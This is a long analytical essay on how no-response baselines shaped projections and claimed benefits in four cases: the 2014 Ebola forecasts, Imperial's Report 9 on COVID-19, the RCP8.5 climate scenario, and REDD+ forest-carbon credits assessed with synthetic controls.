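Cases in the two countries together were doubling about every 20 days. The model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if neither interventions nor community behaviour changed. The team suspected that many cases went unreported, so they compared the model's figure for hospital beds in use on 28 August with experts' estimates. The gap implied 2.5 true cases for every reported one, which raised the projection to 1.4 million.

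In the same model, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in the first two groups by late December. In one scenario, a 90-day expansion of treatment units starting on 23 September led to a peak of 1,335 new cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178.

The model was accurate at first, with estimates for mid-September within 9% of the reported cases in each country. But this tested only about two weeks of a projection that ran for nearly 21 weeks, and in the example above, two very different outbreaks match for 60 days. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

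### Why so few of the projected cases occurred

Early in 2015, The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* put the number of people infected at just over 22,000, including those in Guinea, which the projection had left out. As a forecast, 550,000 was therefore at least 25 times too high. Many people compared the official count with 1.4 million instead, which exaggerates the error because the 1.4 million included unreported cases. The correction for unreported cases was probably also too large. In January, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) gave lower factors of 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone, although reporting had also improved by then.

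Widespread immunity cannot explain the shortfall. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths in the three countries by November 2015, far below 1% of their population. Ebola may have run out of people to infect within some families and villages, but R fell mainly because people isolated the sick, buried the dead safely and avoided contact. It is uncertain how much of this would have happened without foreign aid.

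*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, CDC's later review of its own work by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports an estimate that interventions in Liberia prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Community care and safe burial accounted for twice as many of these as treatment units did. The estimate compares the epidemic with a modelled one in which nobody took these measures, so it is good evidence that isolation and safe burial worked, but not that Liberians would have gone without them if aid had not come.

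The review also quotes a judgement that CDC's predictions "closely matched the actual case trajectory after effective intervention". The predictions were right that cases would fall quickly once enough patients were isolated, but the numbers match less well. According to The Economist, the epidemic levelled off at about 1,000 new cases a week, while the scenario that began on 23 September peaked at more than 9,000. This is partly because isolation spread faster than that scenario assumed. By October, about 55% of patients in Liberia were in treatment units or safer community settings, compared with 21% in the scenario's first month.

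Some of the aid came too late to explain the fall in cases. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that the 11 treatment units the US military had built in Liberia had treated a total of 28 Ebola patients. Cases in Lofa County, once the worst-hit part of Liberia, had fallen from hundreds a week in August to four in the first week of November, according to Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. Other foreign agencies were treating patients and training local staff well before then, so Liberians did not necessarily stop the epidemic alone. But the gap between 550,000 and 22,000 is a poor measure of what the American units achieved.

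CDC's overestimate was typical. Chretien and colleagues found that 18 of 22 published forecasts that assumed no further response overestimated the number of cases. Forecasts that included some slowing of growth had about 90% less error. *Forecasting the 2014 West African Ebola Outbreak*, a separate review of 26 papers, found that forecasts of less than two months were generally more accurate than those of more than ten weeks, except those from simple statistical models that explicitly included a decline in the rate of spread.

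This is strong evidence for forecasting with a baseline that includes the expected response. It can't show how many cases there would have been without aid, because the reviewers compared every forecast with what happened when aid was given. The most accurate models also could not estimate what any particular intervention would achieve, which officials most needed to know.

### Report 9 on COVID-19

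*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), published on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about COVID-19. The projections came from a simulation in which people meet at home, school, work and in the wider community. Ferguson and colleagues based their R₀ of 2.4 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, using Chinese data adjusted for Britain's older population. In the simulation, the virus infected 81% of the population, and demand for critical care peaked at more than 30 times the number of beds. The projected deaths did not include the effects of overwhelmed hospitals.

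Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced it. Earlier in the report, they had written that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments required nothing. Soon afterwards, a headline in Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade magazine, gave 2.2 million deaths as the predicted toll of COVID-19 without mentioning the scenario that figure depended on.

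The team also simulated a milder policy of isolating patients, quarantining their households and social distancing for people over 70. In the simulation, this roughly halved deaths but still left hospitals overwhelmed, so the team recommended measures strong enough to push R below 1.

### What the replication tested

Physicists at the University of Edinburgh later reran the simulation with a cleaned-up version of the code. In *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reproduced the main results, allowing for random variation of about 5%. They found that the model could follow British deaths closely if R₀ was between 3 and 3.5 instead of 2.4. One of them, Graeme Ackland, wrote in a commentary that the model had "proved remarkably accurate", and Scheuber and van Elsland of Imperial's communications staff quoted it.

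That verdict concerns a simulation with interventions, because Britain intervened. Deaths in a locked-down country cannot test the figure of 510,000, which assumes that nobody reacts. Rice and colleagues didn't expect that to happen either. They thought voluntary and mandatory measures would keep R close to 1. They also warned that without a vaccine none of the milder policies in Report 9 would keep deaths below 200,000, and that closing schools could increase the eventual total by postponing infections to a later, deadlier wave.

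Even if nobody changed their behaviour, the simulation may have infected too many people. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that a virus reaches the most sociable and susceptible people first. As they become immune, it spreads more slowly than it would in a population of identical people. In their equation, the share of people eventually infected, x, satisfies

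x = 1 − [1 + (λ − 1)R₀x]^(−1/(λ − 1))

where λ measures how much people differ and approaches 1 when everyone is the same. With an R₀ of 2.4 and a λ of 1.2, which represents the differences between age groups that British models typically included, x is about 80%, almost exactly Report 9's figure. With a λ of 2.9, which one study estimated for England and Scotland, x is only 44%. The higher R₀ that fitted British deaths would bring it back up to between 51% and 56%. Estimates of λ are themselves uncertain, partly because caution and differences between people both slow an epidemic and are hard to tell apart.

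### How much people changed their behaviour on their own

If R₀ is 2.4, people have to cut the contacts that spread the virus by about 58% to bring R down to 1. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson measured how much Americans reduced one kind of contact, visits to businesses. They used mobile phone records covering more than two million businesses and compared places in the same local economy that had different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points. The decline began before stay-at-home orders and was larger where more people had died and at busier shops.

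This is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which nobody reacts. It doesn't show that R would have fallen below 1 without any orders, because people also catch the virus at home, at work and in hospital. Government also influenced this behaviour. Many customers stayed away because officials had told them the virus was dangerous, and some of those officials had read Report 9.

Of the rich European countries, Sweden came closest to having no lockdown in spring 2020. Its government banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older pupils and university students to remote teaching and advised people to work from home, but it never ordered them to stay there. Report 9 projected a death rate for Great Britain if nobody changed behaviour, and at that rate about 80,000 Swedes would have died. By the end of September 2020, after the first wave had subsided, Sweden had recorded about 6,000 deaths.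 But its death rate was about five times Denmark's and roughly ten times those of Norway and Finland, which had imposed stricter measures early. Sweden's experience is strong evidence against the no-response figure, but it doesn't show that stricter rules were useless.

In July 2020, British government departments used an unmitigated epidemic as the baseline for assessing the pandemic's effects, in a paper for SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group. By December they considered that scenario "out of date". The Department of Health and Social Care's *Direct and Indirect Impacts of COVID-19 on Excess Deaths and Morbidity* (2020) replaced it with three months of little or no government intervention, starting at the end of December. In the new scenario, England had 97,000 additional deaths from COVID-19, and up to 76,000 more if hospitals ran out of capacity. The officials stressed that these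 were not predictions and that the true figures could be higher or lower depending on how people behaved. They expected people to keep their distance more when cases were high, but could not estimate by how much.

As with the ozone treaty, the estimated effect of government measures depends on the choice of baseline. In June 2020, Imperial researchers estimated that interventions in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May, including 470,000 in the UK, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They subtracted actual deaths from the number their model predicted without interventions, as Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* explains. This method credits government measures with preventing deaths that people would have prevented anyway by staying at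 home.

Critics of lockdowns can make the same mistake about costs. Wood and colleagues divided £1 trillion of borrowing and lost economic activity by 3 million years of life saved, and got a cost per year of life more than ten times what the National Health Service normally accepts for a treatment. They treated the 3 million as an upper limit, since it came from Report 9's scenario. But the whole £1 trillion counts as a cost of the interventions only if customers frightened of the virus would have kept shopping without them.

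### The UK inquiry and the week before lockdown

The British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later judged the response "too little, too late", in the words of its chair, Heather Hallett. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that governments were right to impose the lockdown, because by then the growth in infections would otherwise have caused an unacceptable loss of life. It also reports that imposing the lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, and that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come sooner.

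The first and third findings are compatible because the necessary action changed as infections grew. Milder measures might have been enough in February, which Hallett called "a lost month" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement, but not by late March.

The figure of 23,000 drew the most criticism. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, objected that the inquiry's summary said modelling "has established" that deaths would have been 48% lower. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, whose team did the modelling, that the calculation moved both the advice of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. He said the full report used more careful wording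 and that the inquiry based its conclusion about timing on all of its evidence rather than on one model.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argued that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). This objection is fair, because people stayed at home partly in response to deaths, and fewer people had died a week earlier. Still, modelling real measures a week earlier requires much less speculation than imagining a country that never reacts, and it would be surprising if acting earlier in a fast-growing epidemic had saved few lives.

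Wood and colleagues question whether the lockdown was needed to turn the epidemic around. In country after country, cases rose, the government imposed a lockdown and cases fell. They argue that this pattern would appear whether or not lockdowns were necessary, because governments impose such drastic measures only while cases are rising, and every wave falls eventually. Wood had estimated from the dates of deaths that new infections in the UK peaked well before 23 March. In a model by Imperial researchers, infections surged until that day, but the model assumed that R stayed constant during lockdown, which Wood and colleagues say distorted the result.

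If infections did peak before the stay-at-home order, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already brought R below 1, which would undermine the claim that only an order could have done so. It would not show that infections would have kept falling as fast or for as long without the order, nor would it support the idea that Britain could have done nothing.

### A planning tool or a forecast

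The Ebola modellers were open about wanting to prompt action. CDC's *Questions and Answers*, published with the projection, called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Ferguson, who also advised WHO on Ebola, told The Economist that one purpose of such projections was "to wake up the world". Donors had given about $155 million by mid-September 2014, and by March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. CDC's review treats its model as one of several reasons for the increase. If so, the forecast partly helped to prevent the outcome it projected, as the modellers had hoped.

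Ferguson described a more limited role for scientists in his evidence to the UK inquiry, the *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). He said that he had never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic. He believed scientists should explain what different policies might do but not use their position to campaign for one, though he acknowledged that others feel a moral duty to speak out when time is short. His two accounts are consistent, since a scientist can warn people of a danger without telling them which policy to choose. However, a scientist who wants a warning to wake people up has a reason to lead with the largest number.

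The defence that these were planning tools is strongest for results that did not depend on the no-response totals. Officials could use CDC's 70% target and its estimate that each month's delay would roughly triple the peak without believing that 1.4 million people would catch Ebola. Ferguson and colleagues found that their ranking of policies changed little when they varied R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 or the death rate from 0.25% to 1%.

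The defence that these projections were conditional is weaker when modellers leave out a condition in describing their own work. Martin Meltzer, who led CDC's modelling, told Scientific American, "if we don't do something, this is what will happen". CDC's published projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behaviour. Meltzer left out the second condition, and without it his claim was probably false, because people in Liberia and Sierra Leone had strong reasons to protect themselves. According to Johnston, the UK inquiry found that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction" between forecasts and scenarios, although Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told it that the scenarios were never meant as predictions.

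Both teams stated their assumptions in the published papers, so it is unfair to say the papers misled anyone. But people often repeat a single large number without its conditions, and both teams could have published beside it an estimate, however uncertain, that included the response they expected.

The Economist predicted in 2015 that after the Ebola projections it would be "harder to catch the world's attention next time", but Report 9 did so within days in 2020.

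## Climate change under "business as usual"

Many scientists mistook a climate scenario called RCP8.5 for a forecast, as journalists and ministers did with epidemic scenarios. For about a decade, these scientists described it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow unless governments acted on climate change, although the researchers who built it had meant it as an extreme case.

### How researchers built RCP8.5

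An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas people might release over the coming decades, given assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Researchers produce these scenarios with models of the economy and the energy system, and climate models then calculate the resulting warming. Large climate models take so much computing time to run that modelling groups can use only a handful of scenarios, so the choice of scenarios shapes a great deal of later research.

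*The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes how researchers chose RCP8.5. After 2007 they wanted to replace scenarios from the late 1990s. Climate modellers needed the new ones by 2010 for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. That was too soon to work out full social and economic storylines, so the researchers picked four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) from the published literature and left the storylines for later. The number in each name (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5) is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, which measures how far human activity has upset the Earth's energy balance.

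The researchers who chose the RCP forcing levels wanted them to be far apart, partly because strong warming is easier to tell from natural variation. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so about nine in ten of those had lower forcing. The percentile was based on scenarios that modellers had chosen to run, not a random sample of possible futures, so it doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening in a world without policy.

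RCP8.5 combined fast population growth with slow technological progress and a huge expansion of coal, to at least five times the present level by 2100. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, note that coal investment costs kept falling in the scenario, while solar, wind and nuclear power got no cheaper with experience. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century. (This figure and those below are relative to pre-industrial temperatures.)

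### How the extreme case became the baseline

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had only one pathway to represent inaction. Richard Moss and colleagues, who had set out the plan for the new scenarios, warned against this comparison. The four pathways assumed different populations, economies and technologies, so the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 did not measure the effect of policy.

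The original description was also ambiguous. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the scenario, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant it was at the high end of a range of business-as-usual scenarios, but many readers took it to be the only one. Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the storylines that could have corrected this impression, came out in 2017, about five years late, when hundreds of papers had already called RCP8.5 business as usual. The no-policy versions of the SSPs ranged from 5.0 to 8.5 watts per square metre, and only one of the five storylines could reach 8.5.

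Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, put most of the blame on the IPCC. Its first report, in 1990, included a business-as-usual scenario. When the IPCC was preparing a new set of scenarios for 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted it to state how likely each one was, because users would otherwise have to work out the probabilities themselves. His colleagues refused, arguing that nobody can assess such probabilities a century ahead, and the 2000 report said that a single business-as-usual scenario was "neither desirable nor possible". According to Pielke and Ritchie, the IPCC then ignored its own advice and labelled RCP8.5 as business as usual. They counted almost 7,200 papers using RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021.

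The IPCC did not create the scenario, however. It assesses scenarios that other researchers produce, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*. But an institution can turn a scenario someone else created into a baseline simply by offering researchers a few scenarios, only one of which assumes no climate policy, and not correcting the label "business as usual".

Some senior scientists defended the label. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (Pielke 2026) quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, that it remained "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place. RCP8.5 certainly had no climate policies, but most people understand "business as usual" to mean what will probably happen if nothing changes, and the scenario's creators never claimed that RCP8.5 described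 this.

### The argument over coal

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi objected mainly to the scenarios' assumptions about coal. World coal use per person had been roughly steady since the 1920s, apart from a rise in the 2000s that came mostly from China. Yet it grew for a long period in 98% of the no-policy scenarios in the database for the IPCC's fifth report. They traced this to a 1997 theory by the energy researcher Hans-Holger Rogner that companies learn as they extract fuel, so extraction keeps getting cheaper. Rogner assumed a gain of 1% a year, a rate nobody had tested against data for coal. At that rate, fuel that costs $40 a barrel to extract today would cost $24 in 50 years, and eventually almost any coal in the ground would be worth mining. These models went to the opposite extreme from *The Limits to Growth*, in which rising extraction costs brought growth to an end.

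By a rough calculation, the scenario needed about 38,000 exajoules of coal between 2016 and 2100. This assumes that production rose in a straight line from about 150 exajoules in 2016 to five times that level in 2100. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi cite recent estimates of recoverable coal that range from 8,000 to 25,500 exajoules. Better technology and higher prices can make more coal recoverable, so the scenario isn't physically impossible, but mining would have to improve enormously while competing energy sources did not.

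Few researchers had tried to estimate how likely such a future was, and their estimates varied widely. One study gave RCP8.5 a 12% chance, but it treated coal estimates from as early as 1913 as being as reliable as recent ones. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that leaving out the obsolete estimates would bring the probability close to zero. An expert survey that Hausfather described in 2019 gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures. A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus gave a 35% chance that the world would exceed it. Even 35% is too low to justify saying that such an outcome will happen by default.

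In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the argument to a wider audience in *Nature*, asking researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome because falling clean-energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making it less plausible every year. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, replied on RealClimate (2020), a blog run by climate scientists, that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine with him, "but just not very substantive".

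Whether he was right depends on the kind of study. A physicist who uses RCP8.5 to see how storms respond to strong warming can delete the phrase "business as usual" without changing anything else. But if an economist uses RCP8.5 to estimate the cost of doing nothing, deleting the phrase isn't enough, because the estimate depends largely on the scenario.

### The defence that emissions were on track

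The best-known defence of RCP8.5 came later that year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that the scenario's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total. They also called the scenario the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and its emissions in 2100 "highly plausible".

It makes sense to compare cumulative emissions, because they largely determine how much the planet warms. But over a short period they are a poor guide to where emissions are heading. Suppose annual emissions start at the same level in two imaginary worlds. In the first, they grow by 2% every year. In the second, they grow by 3% a year for seven years and then stay constant. After 15 years, total emissions in the two worlds differ by only about 0.5%. If both trends continue for another 80 years, the first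 world will be emitting more than five times as much each year as the second.

Real emissions followed a path similar to the second world's. They rose by about 30% in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared in 2011 and roughly tracked it for a few years before their growth slowed. McSweeney and colleagues report that annual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5. The match in cumulative emissions is therefore weak evidence for the second half of RCP8.5, when most of its extra coal burning would occur.

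A better argument for keeping a high scenario is that the climate may respond more strongly than expected. When researchers ran climate models on RCP8.5's emissions instead of its fixed concentrations, carbon dioxide ended up 44 parts per million higher on average, because warming made the land and oceans absorb less of it or release more. Moderate emissions could therefore lead to severe warming. This is a good reason to study a very warm world, but it isn't evidence that people will burn five times as much coal.

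### Retirement and replacement

RCP8.5 and its close successor, SSP5-8.5, lost their official role in April 2026. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios for the climate models that will inform the next IPCC report. The paper says the high emissions in the old scenarios "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

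None of the seven scenarios describes a world without climate policy. The Medium scenario, a current-policy baseline, keeps policies as they stood in 2025 and leaves out promises that governments have not yet acted on. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating it as the most likely future. The High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries cooperate less and clean technology gets cheaper more slowly. The world burns far more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, although less than the total that geologists think exists.

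The final versions came out lower than the illustrations published in April. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compared the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100. The total was 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5, 4,349 billion in the April version of High and 3,438 billion in the final one. After the full data came out on 1 September, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the scenarios through a simple climate model:

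| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High (policies rolled back) | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (2025 policies kept) | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

The highest scenarios in three successive generations had all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming, so this was the first time in about 25 years that the top of the range had fallen.

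People could easily start treating the High scenario as the next "business as usual". Van Vuuren and colleagues say explicitly that it is neither that nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios, but Pielke is sure that some people will ignore the warning. His baseline would be the range from Medium down to Medium-to-Low, a scenario in which governments strengthen their policies late. Warming in 2100 would be about 2.3–3.0°C across that range. This range is closer to an expected-response baseline, since governments have generally strengthened climate policy over the past two decades. But they could also weaken it, as the United States has done under President Trump.

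All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to farms, economies and people, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage, and including it from the start would count it twice. So in High, as in the ozone simulation, people never respond to the harm as it grows. A separate scenario, High-to-Low, follows nearly the same path until mid-century, when governments cut emissions steeply, as they might after seeing the effects.

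### Progress of 1.7°C or 0.7°C

If the world was heading for RCP8.5 and is now heading for Medium, it has made remarkable progress. In May 2026, Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, worked out how much of this progress was real. They used the April version of Medium, which gave 2.8°C of warming in 2100. RCP8.5 gave about 1.7°C more, or 4.5°C. (Hausfather's later run gave a higher figure for RCP8.5, but the comparison here keeps to the May numbers.)

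They then replaced RCP8.5 with the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's most recent database, which was about 3.5°C:

- Measured from RCP8.5, expected warming has fallen by 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C.
- Measured from the average no-policy scenario, it has fallen by 3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C.

The other 1.0°C is the difference between an extreme no-policy scenario and an average one, and no government or engineer brought it about. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline counts this difference as progress, which makes past progress look more than twice as large as it was.

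The baseline also determines how dangerous inaction appears and how much a new policy seems to offer. Suppose that governments are considering measures that would hold warming to 1.8°C, the result in the new Low scenario:

| Baseline | Warming in 2100 on that baseline | Credit for progress so far | Apparent benefit of reaching 1.8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 1.7°C | 2.7°C |
| Average no-policy scenario | 3.5°C | 0.7°C | 1.7°C |
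| Medium (current policies) | 2.8°C | None | 1.0°C |

Campaigners who want to stress the danger and governments that want to advertise their record can therefore both gain from choosing RCP8.5. A government deciding what to do next should use the last row, because existing policies and cheap solar panels are already in place. The 1.0°C is still a large benefit, and it is enough to justify the measures without the other 1.7°C.

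The 3.5°C figure is uncertain. Hausfather and colleagues call the true baseline "inherently unknowable" and point out that their database dates from 2022, so some of its scenarios already include cheaper clean energy. A no-policy baseline drawn up in 2011 would probably have been a little warmer, which would raise the credit above 0.7°C. But if nearly all the no-policy scenarios share the same mistaken assumption about coal, averaging them doesn't remove the error, and the credit should be smaller.

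Projections from the time offer a partial check. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that follows national policies, projected 3.6°C of warming. In 2026 it projected 2.6°C, about 1°C less. Each projection is based on the policies and action in place when it was made, so the fall reflects what changed after 2015 and leaves out the effect of earlier government action. It also includes improvements in technology that might have come anyway. The fall suggests that the true figure is nearer to 0.7°C than to 1.7°C, though it doesn't confirm 0.7°C exactly.

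### Whether cheap solar power was part of the default

The 0.7°C combines the effects of policy and technology, and much of the technology is solar power. If solar panels would have become cheap without climate policy, their effect belongs in the baseline, and less of the 0.7°C should be credited to policy. Their effect counts as part of the intervention if policy made them cheap.

Hausfather and colleagues lean towards the second view. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s, and the US Department of Energy funded research in the 1970s. German and Japanese subsidies created a large market in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment then helped cut costs dramatically. Governments were involved at nearly every stage, but not all of this was climate policy. Bell Labs was not trying to prevent global warming, and China also wanted an export industry. Someone who predicts a bad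 outcome "unless governments act on climate change" can more easily count the German subsidies as such action than the Chinese factories. Hausfather and colleagues accept that clean energy would probably have kept getting cheaper even without the 2015 Paris Agreement.

The date of the claim matters too. The Green Revolution belonged in Ehrlich's 1968 baseline because farmers were already planting the new wheat. By the same reasoning, a baseline drawn up in 2011 should have included some further fall in solar costs, because the subsidies and factories already existed, but RCP8.5 left this out. The speed of the fall would have been harder to foresee. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on both the RCPs and the 2026 scenarios, told Hausfather in 2019 that solar and wind had become cheap much faster than expected.

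Solar panels are now cheap, whether or not policy made them so, and people would still know how to build them if subsidies were repealed. This is why Hausfather thinks that even a rollback of climate policy would not bring back the coal use in RCP8.5. It is also why countries that abandon climate policy are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. They can still buy panels that other countries' policies made affordable, just as countries with no Y2K repair programme still received patches from suppliers. If such a country's emissions kept falling, that would show that it no longer needs the policies, but not that the world never needed them.

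### Whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible

In May 2026, President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. He confused the IPCC with the scenario's creators and misread the announcement, which said that such high emissions had *become* implausible. The scenarios' designers and their critics disagree about whether such emissions were ever plausible.

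Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised RCP8.5 for years, argues that this high-emissions scenario was never plausible. He and Ritchie trace the error to 1980s reports of almost unlimited cheap coal in China and Siberia, which were used in the first IPCC scenarios and kept in later ones. On their account, researchers chose RCP8.5 to suit climate models and to match older studies, without checking whether its economy made sense. They called its continued use one of the century's "most significant failures of scientific integrity". If they are right, ruling out RCP8.5 corrected a mistake, and climate policy deserves no credit for the change.

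Chris Smith, a co-author of the 2026 scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026) also credits action on emissions for this change. A researcher who had debated the issue with both Hausfather and Pielke replied in *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* that naming climate policy as the main reason was "revisionist history".

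Coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011, and clean alternatives were expensive, so it was reasonable then to worry that rapid growth would continue for some time. It was much less reasonable to expect that growth to last until 2100, because it came mainly from China's industrialisation. Hausfather and colleagues similarly accept that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, but think that a doubling was possible.

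Even if Smith is right, policy deserves credit for only part of the 1.7°C. Suppose that in 2011 a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of ending up 1.0°C warmer than the average no-policy scenario. Removing that risk, and leaving the other possibilities unchanged, would lower expected warming by about 0.1°C. That reduction could matter more than its size suggests, because the last degree of warming may do far more damage than the first.

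Pielke's criticism is strongest against the claim that without climate policy the world would probably warm by more than 4°C by 2100. The evidence never supported "probably", and the people who built the scenario said so. Such warming is still possible. Under the Medium scenario, the chance of reaching 4°C is about 3% by 2100, rising to about 25% by 2150 if emissions continue. Under High, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is about 60%.

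## Forests that would be cleared without carbon credits

Developers of forest-carbon projects claim that people will cut down a particular forest unless someone pays to protect it. They can sell more credits if they forecast more clearing, whereas climate researchers did not earn more when RCP8.5 projected more warming. Until recently, developers also wrote the forecasts themselves.

### How a forecast becomes credits

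The industry calls these projects REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A developer sells credits to pay for work such as patrols or help for local farmers. Each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Trade in REDD+ credits reached $863 million in 2021 (Teo, Tan and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets*).

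Verra, the largest certifier, described the procedure in a 2023 review. The developer and local partners study past clearing in the surrounding region and forecast how much forest would be lost without the project. An auditor checks this baseline and Verra registers the project. The developer later measures how much forest was lost, an auditor checks the measurement, and Verra issues credits for the difference.

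Suppose a developer forecasts that people will clear 1,000 hectares of a forest over ten years without its project, and they clear 300 with the project in place. The developer claims a saving of 700 hectares. Over the same years, similar forests of the same size without a project lose 350 hectares each, so the estimated saving is only 50. If clearing a hectare releases 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide and each credit represents one tonne, the developer can sell 210,000 credits, but the comparison supports only 15,000. If the developer had done nothing, people would have cleared about 350 hectares, and the claimed saving would still have been 650.

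Nobody in this procedure gains from a low forecast of deforestation. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out that certifiers typically collect a fee for each credit and that developers hire their own auditors. The auditors check only whether a developer followed the certifier's rules, not whether those rules produce good forecasts.

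### Building a comparison from other forests

The 350 hectares in the example is an estimate of a counterfactual. Researchers often make such estimates with a method called synthetic control. One unprotected forest rarely resembles the project closely enough, so they take a weighted average of several, choosing weights that make the average match the project's characteristics and its history of clearing before the project began. They then keep the weights fixed and use the average clearing after that date as their estimate.

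Suppose the project forest lost 120 hectares in the ten years before the project, while forest A lost 100 and forest B lost 200. A mixture of 80% A and 20% B matches this, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. If A then loses 300 hectares during the project and B loses 550, the project forest's estimated loss without protection is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 550 = 350 hectares.

Comparison forests have an advantage over a forecast because they experience the same changes in beef prices, exchange rates and law enforcement as the project. To check the method, researchers can choose the weights using the early pre-project years and see whether the weighted mixture tracks the project in the later pre-project years. They can also run placebo tests by applying the method to forests that never had a project. If these forests often show gaps as large as the project's, the project's gap may be due to chance.

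### Brazil and six other countries

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 projects with synthetic controls built from rural properties. Four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, but only one, Maísa, had a gap larger than the placebo tests would produce by chance. Nearly 40% of the credits issued to Maísa may still not have reflected real emission reductions.

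The main cause was that Brazil's government cut deforestation in the Amazon sharply between 2004 and 2012, while most developers had assumed that earlier rates would continue. They therefore claimed credit for a decline that was also happening in places without projects.

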